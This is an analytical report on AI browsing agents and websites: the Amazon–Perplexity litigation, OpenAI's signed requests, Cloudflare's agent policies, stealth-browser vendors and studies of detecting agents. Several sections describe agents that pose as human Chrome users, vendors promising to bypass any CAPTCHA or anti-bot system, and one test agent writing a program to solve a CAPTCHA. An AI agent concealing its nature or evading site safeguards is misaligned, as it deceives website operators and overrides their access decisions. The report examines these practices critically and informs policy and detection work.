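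Amazon has not yet backed its warnings with strong evidence. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that the appeals court found its proof of a security risk limited. The judges also doubted that a worse shopping experience would damage Amazon's reputation, because customers who had chosen to use the Assistant would blame the Assistant. That seems right when the Assistant searches for products clumsily, but it is less convincing when the Assistant orders the wrong item, because the customer still has to ask Amazon for the refund.

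On security, Perplexity says that Comet stores login details only on the customer's computer, not on Perplexity's servers. Its stronger argument is that customers should be free to choose their own shopping software. Amazon already knows who is shopping because the customer has logged in, and the customer remains responsible for the account. Telling Amazon which software the customer uses would mainly help Amazon block it. People don't ask a shop's permission to use a password manager, and a shop that could veto any such tool could favour its own.

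Several groups that don't sell shopping agents supported Perplexity's appeal. The digital-rights organisation EFF filed *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), with support from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the AI research group EleutherAI. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a separate brief urging the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation of the computer-crime laws (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*). The groups' main concern was the reach of a criminal law, which someone can share while still thinking that agents should identify themselves.

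The appeals court accepted part of the argument about choice. The judges wrote that blocking the agent would leave shoppers with fewer options and "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". But they were referring to a total ban on Comet's agent from Amazon. Nobody had asked them to consider a milder order letting the agent shop if it identified itself.

Such an order would have tested both companies' claims. Amazon says it wants openness, but it reserves the right to block agents that identify themselves, so it offers Perplexity nothing in return for identifying its agent. Perplexity says it is defending its users' right to choose their tools, but it could defend that right in court while identifying its agent. It would probably lose access to Amazon during the case, but that commercial loss is a poor justification for not identifying the agent.

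### Proceedings since the appeal

On 18 August 2026, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the three judges had failed to follow *Power Ventures*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case then returned to the district court. Amazon's claims are still pending there because the appeal concerned only the temporary injunction.

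Constantin reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. It accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the accusation is about how Comet communicates with Amazon, it bears on the fact that the August ruling depends on. The judges had said they might see the matter differently on another record. No court appears to have ruled on the accusation.

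The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant cannot see people's passwords or payment methods.

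Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, observes that Amazon had to rely on its contract with customers. Muse did not send a name that a robots.txt rule could have listed, and the August ruling had made a CFAA claim unlikely to succeed. Amazon evidently still recognised Muse, as it had recognised Comet in August 2025. It can therefore detect at least some undeclared agents without their developers' help, although its block on Comet lasted less than a day, if its account is right.

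Amazon's case against Perplexity appears to be still before the district court as of December 2026. The latest reported step is the amended complaint.

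## OpenAI's signed agent and its unsigned browser

Amazon had to work out for itself that Comet and Muse were agents. OpenAI's cloud agent, ChatGPT agent, spares websites this work by attaching a cryptographic signature to its requests, as does the cloud browser in a later product, ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's Atlas, one of the AI browsers in the Tow Center's test, appeared to websites as plain Chrome when researchers last examined it.

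### How a website checks a signature

OpenAI signs these requests under Web Bot Auth, which relies on a pair of matching keys. The developer keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but nobody can use the public key to forge one. The process has five steps:

1. The developer creates the two keys and publishes the public one in a directory at a fixed place on its own website.
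2. When the agent requests a page, the developer's system signs certain parts of the request with the private key.
3. The system adds three headers, which are lines of information sent along with a request. They name the signer, list the signed parts with an expiry time, and give the signature itself.
4. The website, or the firewall in front of it, fetches the public key from the signer's directory and checks the signature against the request that arrived.
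5. If the signature matches and has not expired, the site knows who signed the request and can apply whatever rule it has for that signer.

Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*, recorded a real example by asking ChatGPT agent to open a test page and logging what it sent.

| Part of the request | What it contained | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | chatgpt.com | Tells the site whose key directory to use |
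| Signed parts | The site's domain, the type of request, the page's path and the signer's name | Ties the signature to one page on one site |
| Created | 4 August 2025, 20:53:58 UTC | Shows when the signature was made |
| Expires | 21:53:58 UTC, one hour later | Limits how long a copy would work |
| Key identifier | A code for one key | Picks out the right key in the directory |
| Nonce | A random value for this request | Lets the site notice a repeated request |
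| User-agent string | Chrome 138 on a Mac | Names the software, but does not mention ChatGPT |

An impostor who copied these headers could not use them to open another page, because the signature covers the domain and path. The impostor could repeat the same request for up to an hour, unless the site stores the nonce and rejects requests that reuse it.

The signature does not cover the user-agent string. The string was probably wrong, since another header in the same request listed the operating system as Linux. Willison at first thought the omission of ChatGPT's name from the string was dishonest, but then he found the signature and called it a "rock-solid way to identify traffic from ChatGPT agent".

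That is true for a site whose firewall checks signatures. The owner of a small site who only reads the user-agent strings in the server log would have seen what looked like an ordinary visit from Chrome. OpenAI could have made the agent identifiable to both by also putting its name in the user-agent string, as it does for GPTBot.

The same test showed how clumsy the older checks are. Two search crawlers, Microsoft's Bingbot and Russia's YandexBot, visited the test pages soon afterwards. To confirm that they were genuine, Willison had to solve a CAPTCHA and paste Bingbot's network address into a Microsoft tool, and look up YandexBot's address by a different method that Yandex recommends. With Web Bot Auth, a site can use one procedure for every signer.

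ChatGPT Work's cloud browser sends the same three headers as ChatGPT agent and uses the same key directory, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. Firewall services also list it under the entry for ChatGPT agent, so a site's existing rule for ChatGPT agent applies to the newer product.

### How Atlas appeared to websites

In December 2025 the bot-detection company HUMAN compared Atlas with Perplexity's Comet in *ChatGPT Atlas vs Perplexity Comet* (Cirlig and Abu Daula, 2025). It found that both browsers sent the user-agent string of Chrome 142 on a Mac and gave "Google Chrome" in a separate list where browsers state their brand. Other browsers built on Chromium, such as Microsoft Edge, put their own name in that list, so Atlas and Comet resembled Chrome more closely than reusing Chromium's code requires. A possible innocent explanation is compatibility, the reason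 browsers have long borrowed each other's names.

Atlas's design also kept websites from detecting when its agent took over. The agent ran separately from the part of the program that displayed pages, which handled the agent's commands the same way as the user's. Comet's agent, by contrast, worked through a hidden browser extension, which left traces in the page.

Atlas identified itself in one kind of request. When the agent took control of a tab, Atlas showed the user a small preview of the page and fetched the site's icon for it, and the icon request included the words "ChatGPT Atlas". A developer determined to hide its agent would be unlikely to leave this in, so the evidence fits an undeclared agent better than a disguised one. But an icon request is a poor way to declare an agent, because it is separate from the request for the page and few site operators would think to check it.

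These observations are a year old. No one appears to have published a similar test of Atlas in late 2026, so Atlas may now behave differently. OpenAI's instructions for recognising signed traffic cover only the cloud browser.

### Why a developer might sign one product and not the other

OpenAI loses little by signing its cloud agent's requests, since many sites would refuse requests from a data centre anyway. The signature gives willing sites a way to let the agent in. Requests from the Atlas browser, however, look like a person's, and signing them would give sites a simple way to refuse traffic that they currently admit.

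There are also technical reasons to leave Atlas's requests unsigned. A private key is easy to guard on OpenAI's servers but much harder to guard inside a program installed on millions of computers, where someone could extract it and sign anything. OpenAI could avoid this by giving each copy of Atlas its own key or by signing requests on its servers, but signing on its servers would reveal to OpenAI every page the agent opens. People also do much of the browsing in Atlas themselves, and signing those visits would wrongly mark them as automated.

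These difficulties better explain why Atlas doesn't sign its agent's requests than why it doesn't name the agent in the user-agent string. Atlas can detect when its agent is in control, since it shows the user a preview then, and adding a word to the string requires no cryptography. Impostors could copy the word, but the real agent's visits would still be labeled. Whether the omission is dishonest is a separate question from whether it was profitable. OpenAI's practice matches its commercial interest in both products, but that alone does not show that OpenAI chose the practice for commercial reasons.

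### Access for agents that sign

The main attraction of signing is allowlisting, where a site or its firewall lets a named visitor through. OpenAI gives site operators instructions for doing this with Akamai, Cloudflare and HUMAN. Sites hosted by Vercel, a web hosting company, don't have to do anything, because Vercel already recognises the traffic. Other sites can check the signatures themselves. If a server along the way strips out the signature headers, the site can't verify where a genuine visit came from.

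In August 2025 Cloudflare created a category called signed agents for this kind of traffic. Lee's *The age of agents* gives three conditions for inclusion: end users generally direct the agent, the platform it runs on signs its requests, and the agent follows Cloudflare's policy for the category. The first members were ChatGPT agent, Block's open-source agent Goose, and two companies that rent out cloud browsers, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* now lists OpenAI's agent as verified and its access as "intermediary", the label for bots that end users can control.

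OpenAI's signed cloud browser does not yet cover the visits where identity matters most. At launch, it could not sign in to websites or complete payments. In a sample of 281,627 agent visits from October 2026, the security company Cequence found that 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products. The other 15% involved booking, buying, signing in or managing an account, where an impostor can do the most harm.

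### Attackers who pose as AI agents

The best argument for signatures is that attackers impersonate AI agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reports that an online marketplace received 414,210 visits in one October week under the name of a widely used consumer agent. All of them went to the sign-in page, where attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk, and all of them failed. That week, these false visits outnumbered all the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries by about three to two.

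A site that admits any visitor using an agent's name would have let these attackers reach its sign-in page. If the real agent signs every request, the site can safely refuse visitors that use the name without a valid signature. If the agent signs only some requests, the site must either turn away real customers or keep admitting impostors. Signing therefore protects an agent's reputation only if the developer does it consistently.

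Pogorelec also describes the reverse case. In September 2026, the day after an unnamed consumer platform launched a personal agent, new traffic appeared on a large telecom company's sites. Within three weeks, it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping baskets while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser.

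A browser update exposed the automated traffic. The telecom company's human customers took about two weeks to move to the new version, while about 98% of this traffic switched within 48 hours, as happens when one operator updates a whole fleet of cloud browsers. The traffic was judged automated but harmless and was allowed to continue under monitoring, so the agent's developer gained access for its customers without declaring anything, even after detection.

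Cequence advises sites to watch what a visitor does and give little weight to its name. That is sensible for stopping password attacks, and a valid signature does not show that a visit is harmless. But a signature lets a site decide how to treat a visitor before sending the first page, when there is no behaviour to judge yet.

### The cost of being recognisable

A signature also makes an agent easy to block. Cloudflare's own cloud browser signs its requests and always receives a bot score of 1, the score for visitors that are certainly automated. When Lee introduced signed agents, Cloudflare promised its largest customers a way to write firewall rules that apply to all signed agents as a group. A site could then admit or block all of them with one rule.

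Cloudflare then stopped admitting verified bots automatically, a change it announced in *Your site, your rules* (2026). Verification would now only make a bot eligible for admission, and the site's policy for the bot's category would decide whether it got in. All customers, including those on free plans, can set separate policies for search, agents and training. For each category, they can allow the traffic, block it everywhere or block it only on pages with advertisements.

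The defaults of 15 September leave search crawlers alone. For agents, they depend on the page and on when the domain joined Cloudflare.

| Where the agent goes | Cloudflare's default |
|---|---|
| Page with advertisements on a new domain | Blocks the agent |
| Page without advertisements on a new domain | Adds no block |
| Any page on a domain that joined earlier | Adds no new block to the owner's settings |

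A new domain here means a new customer's site or an existing customer's new site. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* indicated that the changes would also affect free accounts, but according to Cloudflare's documentation, the default for agents applies only to new domains. Cloudflare detects the advertisements automatically, and owners can change the setting.

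Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots* says the block covers verified bots that Cloudflare classifies as agents, "plus additional unverified bots" of the same kind. ChatGPT-User therefore cannot open an article on a new news site that runs advertisements unless the owner allows it. It can still open pages on a new shop's site that has no advertisements.

This policy does not affect agents that Cloudflare fails to recognise. Cloudflare's *Changelog* describes the same limit in a tool that shows site owners which AI assistants are logging in to accounts, where requests from unrecognised assistants "appear as ordinary traffic". Cloudflare ended its July announcement by promising a web where "being honest about what you do earns you more access, not less". But on a new site with advertisements, its default gives agents less access if they identify themselves, at least until the owner changes it.

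A single policy for all agents was also too coarse for some site owners. In *One size doesn't fit all*, Alvey (2026) argued that businesses need to decide service by service, and gave the example of a publisher that wants to admit every bot except Perplexity's because it is negotiating a deal with the company. If a site blocks the whole category, it shuts out well-behaved agents because of how others behave.

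Cloudflare partly met this complaint on 4 November, when *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) introduced controls for personal agents. Site owners can now set a separate policy for each of the most widely used agents, though smaller agents still share a common policy. They can also act against one customer's account without blocking everyone else who uses the same assistant. Both changes make it less risky for a developer to identify its agent, because a site that objects to one agent or one user no longer has to refuse them all.

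### An illustration with two rival agents

An example with invented numbers shows why these rules matter to competitors. Suppose two developers sell equally capable agents, and customers give each agent one task on each of 100 websites. Twenty of the sites allow agents that identify themselves, and the other 80 block them. All 100 try to block automated visitors that do not identify themselves, but their bot detection catches only one in five. An agent that identifies itself then completes 20 tasks, while one that hides completes 80.

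| | Agent B declares itself | Agent B hides |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A declares itself** | A completes 20, B completes 20 | A completes 20, B completes 80 |
| **Agent A hides** | A completes 80, B completes 20 | A completes 80, B completes 80 |

Each developer's agent completes 60 more tasks if the developer hides its identity, whatever the rival does. If only one of them declares its agent, customers can choose between a product that works on 20 sites and one that works on 80. An agent is disguised if its developer leaves out its name to gain this advantage.

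The developers would gain nothing by agreeing to declare their agents, because each would drop from 80 tasks to 20. Hiding their agents harms the websites, not the rival developer, so competition gives neither developer a reason to want it stopped. Any change has to come from the websites, the law or a developer willing to lose business.

Websites can change the result by welcoming more declared agents. With the same bot detection, declaring becomes the better choice for a developer once more than 80 of the 100 sites welcome them. Better detection lowers that threshold. If sites catch a share *d* of the agents that hide, declaring is better whenever the share of sites that welcome declared agents is greater than 1 − *d*. For example, if sites caught 70% of hidden agents, the threshold would be 30%.

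Nobody seems to have measured the share of sites that welcome agents, and it may be much higher than 20%. Most of the publishers' sites in TollBit's data do not disallow Anthropic's fetcher in robots.txt, though they may still block it with a firewall. Tasks are also spread unevenly across sites, so a shopping agent loses far more business if Amazon refuses it than if an average site does.

The example also leaves out some advantages of declaring an agent. A site that welcomes agents may let a recognised one through checks that would stop an unknown visitor at the payment page, and the developer of a declared agent is less likely to be sued. However, the telecom company detected an undeclared agent and still let it in, so detection does not always prevent an agent from completing its task.

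### Who signs, and for whom

Web Bot Auth builds on a general method for signing web requests that became an internet standard, RFC 9421, in February 2024. Cloudflare announced its use for bots in May 2025. Rules for identifying agents and the people behind them are less settled. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reported in November that a new coalition was taking agent identity to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes such standards. The coalition's members were unnamed, so it is unclear whether the developers of undeclared agents have joined.

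One open problem is that the company signing a request may not be the one operating the agent. Browserbase joined Cloudflare's programme in the same month that Perplexity blamed Browserbase for the traffic Cloudflare had reported. A Browserbase signature can prove that a request came from Browserbase's machines, but it does not show which customer rented them. Even if every request in that dispute had carried a Browserbase signature, Cloudflare could not have told from the signatures how many were made for Perplexity.

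As a remedy, Cloudflare proposed in July 2026 that a platform passing on requests for other companies add a line to each request naming the company it is acting for. The platform could also state how that company will use the content. A site that allows OpenAI could then admit OpenAI's agent even when it arrives through another company's browsers. But the site would have to trust the platform to name its customer truthfully, and a platform paid to disguise its customers' agents would have no reason to do so.

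### The objection that a few companies become gatekeepers

If websites admit only agents they can recognise, the companies that identify those agents gain a lot of power. Perplexity made this complaint about Cloudflare in 2025. Cloudflare has since described this power itself, calling the loss of trusted status across the domains on its network "a deterrent with teeth" in July. Its tools for charging agents also give it a financial interest.

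The usual reply is that the signature scheme is open. Developers publish keys on their own websites, and any site can use those keys to check signatures without Cloudflare's help. Akamai, HUMAN and Vercel check signatures too. Site owners also make the final choice, since they can change every default.

This answers the objection to the cryptography but not the objection to the lists. For Cloudflare to recognize a program as a signed agent, its developer must not only provide a valid signature but also apply to Cloudflare, which decides whether the agent meets its policy. A new developer can publish a key in an afternoon, but a fifth of the web may still treat its agent as an unknown bot. Default settings also matter, because many site owners never change them.

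Cloudflare's treatment of the large search companies strengthens the objection. In July it planned to block crawlers that combine search with training, including those of Google, Apple and Microsoft, on sites that had chosen to block training. It argued that such crawlers give established search companies an unfair advantage, which "incentivizes new players to be evasive". By September it had softened the plan, and sites can now tell the three companies' crawlers not to use their pages for training while still admitting them for search (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*).

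The compromise was reasonable because few site owners can do without being listed on Google. But Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* that the settings for agents did not change. Agent developers had less leverage because their products bring sites fewer readers.

The other part of the objection is about privacy, and Cloudflare partly concedes it. It wrote in July that its system of trust may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable", and that small sources of traffic need privacy. A large company can sign for millions of users without revealing which of them sent a request, but someone who runs a personal agent with their own key would be recognisable on every site that checked it. Cloudflare suggests exploring ways to limit each visitor's requests without identifying the visitor, but Web Bot Auth does not do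 this.

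## Agent software sold as able to pass for a person

Perplexity denied disguising its software, but other companies advertise that theirs can pass for a person. Browser Use, a San Francisco start-up, makes a widely used open-source library for building AI agents and rents out cloud browsers for agents to run in. It advertises the browsers on a page headed *Stealth browsers that websites treat as a person*. An illustration on the page shows a ticket shop giving a plain automated browser an "Access denied" message, while Browser Use's browser gets a seat.

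### What Browser Use promises

Browser Use promises on its service's web page that websites will see a home internet connection and a normal laptop, and that the service will solve any CAPTCHA. *Stealth Browser Infrastructure* (Zunic, 2025), the company's announcement of the service, calls customers' agents "undetectable, unrestricted, and unstoppable." The company's open-source package, *browser-use 1.0.8*, is similarly promoted with the slogan "Navigate the web like a human does" and the example of an agent that finds a free slot, handles the CAPTCHA and books a driving test.

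It is hard to prove why the developers of Comet and Atlas left out the agent's name, but Browser Use states its purpose in its advertising. An agent that uses one of Browser Use's cloud browsers to enter a site that blocks automated visitors is therefore a disguised agent. Someone who runs the company's free library in their own copy of Chrome, however, may only be using an undeclared agent.

Customers pay extra to make their agents look human. Browser Use charges $5 per gigabyte for traffic that reaches a website from a home connection, 25 times the $0.20 it charges for traffic sent directly from its servers.

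Many customers probably have ordinary reasons to pay. A company may want to collect its own invoices from a supplier's website, which may block automated visitors only because of a default setting. A learner driver who sends an agent to look for an earlier test could do the search by hand. But Browser Use offers more than 1,000 browsers at once. A single learner doesn't need that many, but someone who resells test slots might use them, and they would look like a thousand human visitors to the booking site.

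### A blocked page is a failed task

Companies sell agents that can pass for people because customers want agents that reliably finish their tasks. When Browser Use launched its hosted product in January 2025, it listed "Websites often catch bots" among the main problems its users had described. A customer who asks an agent to book a hire car gets no car whether the model misreads the page or the rental company refuses to send it. Anchor Browser (2026), a competitor, says most customers' evaluations depend on whether an agent's session "survives bot detection and completes its work".

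Researchers who test agents on live websites have published some figures on how often blocks cause failures. *ClawBench* (2026), a test of everyday online tasks, attributed eight of 26 sampled failures by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to anti-bot barriers. In one task, on the document-editing site Overleaf, the agent used part of its budget writing a program to solve a CAPTCHA. Anti-bot barriers also stopped tasks on Instacart, Zillow and Indeed. In *BrowserArena* (2025), where people reviewed agents' work step by step, CAPTCHAs were one of three prominent causes of failure. Neither result gives the share of all tasks that fail because of a block.

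The agent in *Back to Basics* (2026) appeared to websites as desktop Chrome, but the researchers never let it get past a bot check. They had to drop 43 of the 643 tasks in WebVoyager, a common test for browsing agents, and 20 of the 300 in a second test, Online-Mind2Web, because the sites blocked their network. That is about one task in 15 in each test. The true effect of blocks was probably larger, because the researchers removed only sites that blocked them regularly and left occasional blocks in the results.

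An agent is more likely to be blocked when its task involves several websites. If one site in 15 blocks the agent and the blocks are independent, an agent comparing prices on five sites will be blocked at least once 29% of the time.

Blocks also matter more as agents improve. The agent in *Back to Basics* completed only about 26% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks, so leaving out the blocked sites raised its score by less than half a percentage point. Even a far better agent could complete at most 280 of the 300 tasks, or 93%, if it stopped at the same blocks, whereas Browser Use reports 98% on all 300. The comparison is rough because Browser Use used its own automated judge and the tests ran from different networks. Still, for an agent that good, most of the remaining room for improvement is on sites that try to block it.

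There is no agreed way to score an agent when a website blocks it. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), an attempt to make tests of web agents more consistent, found that some evaluations count a CAPTCHA as the agent's failure and others do not report CAPTCHAs at all. It could not establish how CAPTCHAs had affected the 87% score reported for Operator, an early OpenAI agent. It calls the expectation that agents should get past CAPTCHAs by themselves "both unrealistic and ethically problematic". But a test that counts all blocks as failures rewards the developer whose agent gets past them.

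Developers can also hand the problem to the user. Cloudflare lets an agent in its cloud browser pass control to a person when it reaches a login page or an unexpected obstacle, and take control back afterwards. If the obstacle is a CAPTCHA, a human then solves it, as the site intended. But this requires the user to be available, which people buy agents partly to avoid.

### How the vendors rank themselves

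Companies that rent out cloud browsers compete openly on how often their browsers get into protected sites. Browser Use's *The browser that gets through* reports a test from 25 September 2026, in which the company sent its own browser and six competitors' to 100 protected sites, twice each. A language model judged whether the real site had loaded, without knowing which browser was used. Browser Use's browser reached the real site on 90.5% of visits, compared with 73.5% to 82% for its competitors' and 3% for a plain automated browser.

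Browser Use produced these figures itself, and it says the sites are not a fair sample because it picked ones where its browser had got in before and ordinary Chrome had not. The ranking also changes with the test. In an earlier comparison by Browser Use, Browserbase got in only 42% of the time, against 78.5% in September. Other vendors cite tests in which they did best. Anchor Browser points to one by a company called Halluminate, where it had the lowest failure rate at 1.7%, and Spider advertises that it loaded all 80 pages in another.

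An agent that gets into a site may still fail at its task. Browser Use says that its cloud service ran 1.6 million agent tasks in the 30 days to 16 October 2026 and that 95.2% of them "completed", meaning that the agent returned some result, which could include a report that a shop had turned it away. Customers had a language model judge the outcome of 13,807 runs, and it marked 64% as successful. The customers chose which runs to check, so the overall success rate may be higher or lower. The company does not say how many of the failures came from blocks.

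Browser Use's *Benchmarks* also compares shopping agents by how many of 500 shops they completed the same task at. Browser Use's cloud agent scores 91.8%, and Meta's Muse, the assistant that Amazon blocks, scores 61.2%. Browser Use chose the shops and notes that different graders marked different agents, so the gap is weak evidence of the effect of blocking. Customers who use the table to compare products can see how many shops each agent completed, but not whether it identified itself.

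Some vendors offer both identification and disguise. Anchor Browser was among the first members of Cloudflare's programme for signed agents, through which it can identify its customers' agents to sites that welcome them. It also advertises a "stealth mode", which it can sell to disguise agents on other sites.

### Thirty agents compared

Browser Use is unusually frank in its advertising, but few developers say clearly how their agents behave towards websites. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. They were selected from 95 candidates because they could carry out general tasks with little supervision, were open to the public, and had either many users or an important developer. Twelve were chat products, five were browser agents and 13 were tools for automating office work.

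For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and a second researcher checked every entry. Developers then had four weeks to correct mistakes, but gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

| What the Index found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented default practice of disclosing that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| No clear statement on robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or methods of web access | 16 |
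| Published, stable user-agent string and IP addresses | 7 |
| User-agent string like Chrome's, with a home or local IP address | 6 |
| Cryptographically signed requests | 1 |

ChatGPT agent was the only agent that signed its requests. Of the 30 agents, seven had published identifiers and six resembled Chrome, so at least 17 were in neither group.

Staufer and colleagues counted what developers had documented and did not test how any agent behaved, so an agent among the 21 might identify itself even though its developer hasn't written this down. The figure of 21 also covers disclosure to people, such as those who receive an agent's emails, and some of the 13 office tools may rarely visit third-party websites. The figure therefore does not show that 70% of agents hide from websites. The figure of 16 is more useful to a site operator, because it means that for about half of these products the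 operator cannot look up what the agent is supposed to do when a site refuses it.

### What vendors say about misuse

The AI Agent Index's entry for *Browser Use* lists customer terms and a way to report security flaws, but no safety framework or technical guardrails. It also quotes the company's promise to "Bypass any captcha or anti-bot systems automatically". The Index infers from this promise that the agent probably ignores robots.txt, which is a reasonable guess. Browser Use's page for its stealth browsers does not mention misuse, and its discussion of security is mainly about the customer's, such as how to log in without sharing a password.

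Driftstack, a small and little-known vendor of the same kind of service, does publish a policy. Under it, the customer chooses the website and "bears the legal responsibility" for what happens there, and Driftstack does not screen sites in advance. Driftstack bans certain uses outright, on the grounds that they would make its infrastructure "complicit in serious harm".

The argument for holding customers responsible is that only they know what a visit is for. The vendor cannot easily tell a company checking its own prices from a competitor copying them. But Browser Use and its rivals know that many sites refuse automated visitors, because they choose such sites for their tests and advertise the results. A vendor could ask customers for proof of permission before disguising their agents on a particular site, though it would lose sales to vendors that did not ask.

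### Whether the disguise works

Bot services were selling traffic that could evade detection before AI agents existed. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers bought traffic from 20 such services, and it evaded detection between 45% and 53% of the time.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang and colleagues built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a discussion forum. They ran seven agents on it 1,000 times each and had 56 students carry out the same tasks on their own computers. The agents were Atlas, ChatGPT agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern, another open-source agent. The researchers then switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, and six of the seven agents still completed their tasks.

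Cloudflare blocked only Manus, while six other agents got into the same site. Cloudflare's directory lists Manus as a verified bot, and the rule that blocked it includes Manus's name, so Wang and colleagues conclude that Cloudflare probably recognised the agent because it identified itself.

Browser Use says Manus built its browser automation on Browser Use's open-source library, so Manus's openness does not seem to come from special technology. If that is correct, two products with shared code presented themselves differently to the same website, and the one that did not identify itself got in.

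The result is weaker evidence against Cloudflare than it looks, because the researchers tested only its free tools and measured whether those tools blocked agents, not whether they recognised them. ChatGPT agent signs its requests, so Cloudflare may have recognised it and let it through. Cloudflare has since changed its controls for agents.

Browser Use's stealth mode was one of the disguises that backfired when Fayolle and colleagues tested them in early 2026. The company's cloud agent got past Google's reCAPTCHA and Cloudflare's free bot protection in its ordinary mode, but both stopped it when stealth mode was on. The websites recorded data-centre addresses for 98% of the stealth visits, compared with 2% of the ordinary ones. The researchers could not tell whether this was a mistake in Browser Use's set-up. The company may have fixed the problem by September, when its own test had a very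 different result.

### Why near-perfect detection may not carry over to real traffic

Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier, a program that sorts visits by type, on data from their own website. It used only typing, scrolling and mouse movement to tell the seven agents and the students apart. Its F1 score was 0.9994, where 1 means that it sorted every visit correctly.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reached 100% accuracy with a similar method in *Whose Agent Are You?*. Their team at the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran six agents 30 times each through seven test pages and had 30 people visit the same pages. Network traits alone were not enough because Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT looked nearly identical at that level. The agents differed in how they used the mouse and keyboard.

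Detection was easier in these experiments than it would be on a real website, partly because the classifiers had been trained on the same agents doing the same tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on the shop and the forum and then tested it on flight booking, its score using behaviour alone fell from 0.9994 to 0.63. Adding browser traits raised it to 0.97. Neither experiment tested the classifier on an agent that was absent from its training data, but new agents and new versions would visit a real site all the time.

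Some of the clues in the Massachusetts study also would not exist elsewhere. The classifier's data included which test pages a visitor had opened. Four of the six agents skipped one of the exercises in all 30 runs, which helps identify them only on that site. The human visitors all used a laptop belonging to the researchers, which protected their privacy but made them more alike than the public, who use old phones, screen readers and office computers. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may vary with a site's design and decline as agents change.

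Another difficulty is that the Massachusetts classifier reached its perfect score using data from a whole visit. After a visitor's first three requests, its F1 score was a little over 0.6, too low to be much help against an agent that opens one article and leaves.

The number of people tested matters most for anyone who wants to block agents. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human visitors would still classify 30 people in a row correctly about one time in five, so a perfect score on 30 people cannot rule out an error rate that high. TollBit estimated that websites had 31 human visits for every AI visit at the end of 2025. At that ratio, the detector would block 1,550 human visits for every 1,000 AI visits it stopped, and a shop would lose more from that than from letting the agents in.

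### A vendor's test of detection

Companies that sell bot detection have the opposite interest from Browser Use. On 29 October 2026, Resemble AI, which sells tools for detecting AI-generated media, released a program that uses website visitors' behaviour to tell people from agents. The company tested the program itself against agents designed to conceal that they were automated, and said it detected no fewer than 98.8% of them. Six popular rival tools managed only 3.1% to 14.8% in the same test (Rijo, 2026, *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*).

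Resemble AI named the six tools and broke the results down by type of disguise. It did not say how many visits it tested, which agents it used or how often its program mistook a person for an agent.

| | Wang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Resemble AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents tested | 7 | 6 | Not published |
| Runs per agent | 1,000 | 30 | Not published |
| People tested | 56 | 30 | Not published |
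| Best result | F1 score of 1.0 | 100% accuracy | At least 98.8% of agents caught |
| Errors on human visitors | Almost none | None | Not published |

The two university teams also released their code, so other researchers can repeat their experiments. Resemble AI's figure could be accurate, since the university results suggest that today's agents can be identified by their behaviour. Its comparison with the six rival tools is harder to accept. Without a list of the agents tested, readers cannot tell whether the company had trained its program on the same ones, which would give it an advantage over the other tools. The missing error rate for human visitors is a more serious problem, because a program that labelled every visitor an agent would catch 100% of agents.

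## The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act and who answers for an undeclared agent

A website operator who detects an undeclared agent still has to find out who is responsible for the agent's actions. The developer's name does not appear in the site's log, and under the Ninth Circuit's reading of the CFAA, the developer may not be the one who accessed the site. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, a bill before the US Congress, would penalise some uses of agents that do not identify themselves.

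### Tracing one mistaken booking

Suppose a customer asks the agent in an AI browser to reserve a room at a small hotel that takes no deposit. The hotel's confirmation page loads slowly, so the agent concludes that the reservation failed and keeps trying until it has reserved 12 rooms. One guest arrives, and the hotel has lost the chance to sell the other 11 rooms.

The hotel's log shows visits from a home broadband connection by what appears to be Chrome. The form gives the customer's name, so the hotel can ask what happened. The customer truthfully says they asked for one room. Unless the hotel recorded typing and mouse movements, it can't tell whether an agent or a person sent the 12 forms. The customer knows which browser they used but may have no record of what its agent did, and without that record the hotel can't connect the forms to the agent's developer.

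The developer may have the missing evidence. Comet's agent, for example, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, so a developer with this design could keep a record of each step. But the developer may have deleted the record, and it has little reason to volunteer evidence of its product's mistake. Suing for the record could easily cost more than 11 hotel rooms.

| Who | What they may know | What stands in the hotel's way |
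|---|---|---|
| Broadband provider | Which household used the network address | It will normally want a court order |
| Customer | Which agent they used and what they asked for | They may not answer, or may be unable to prove it |
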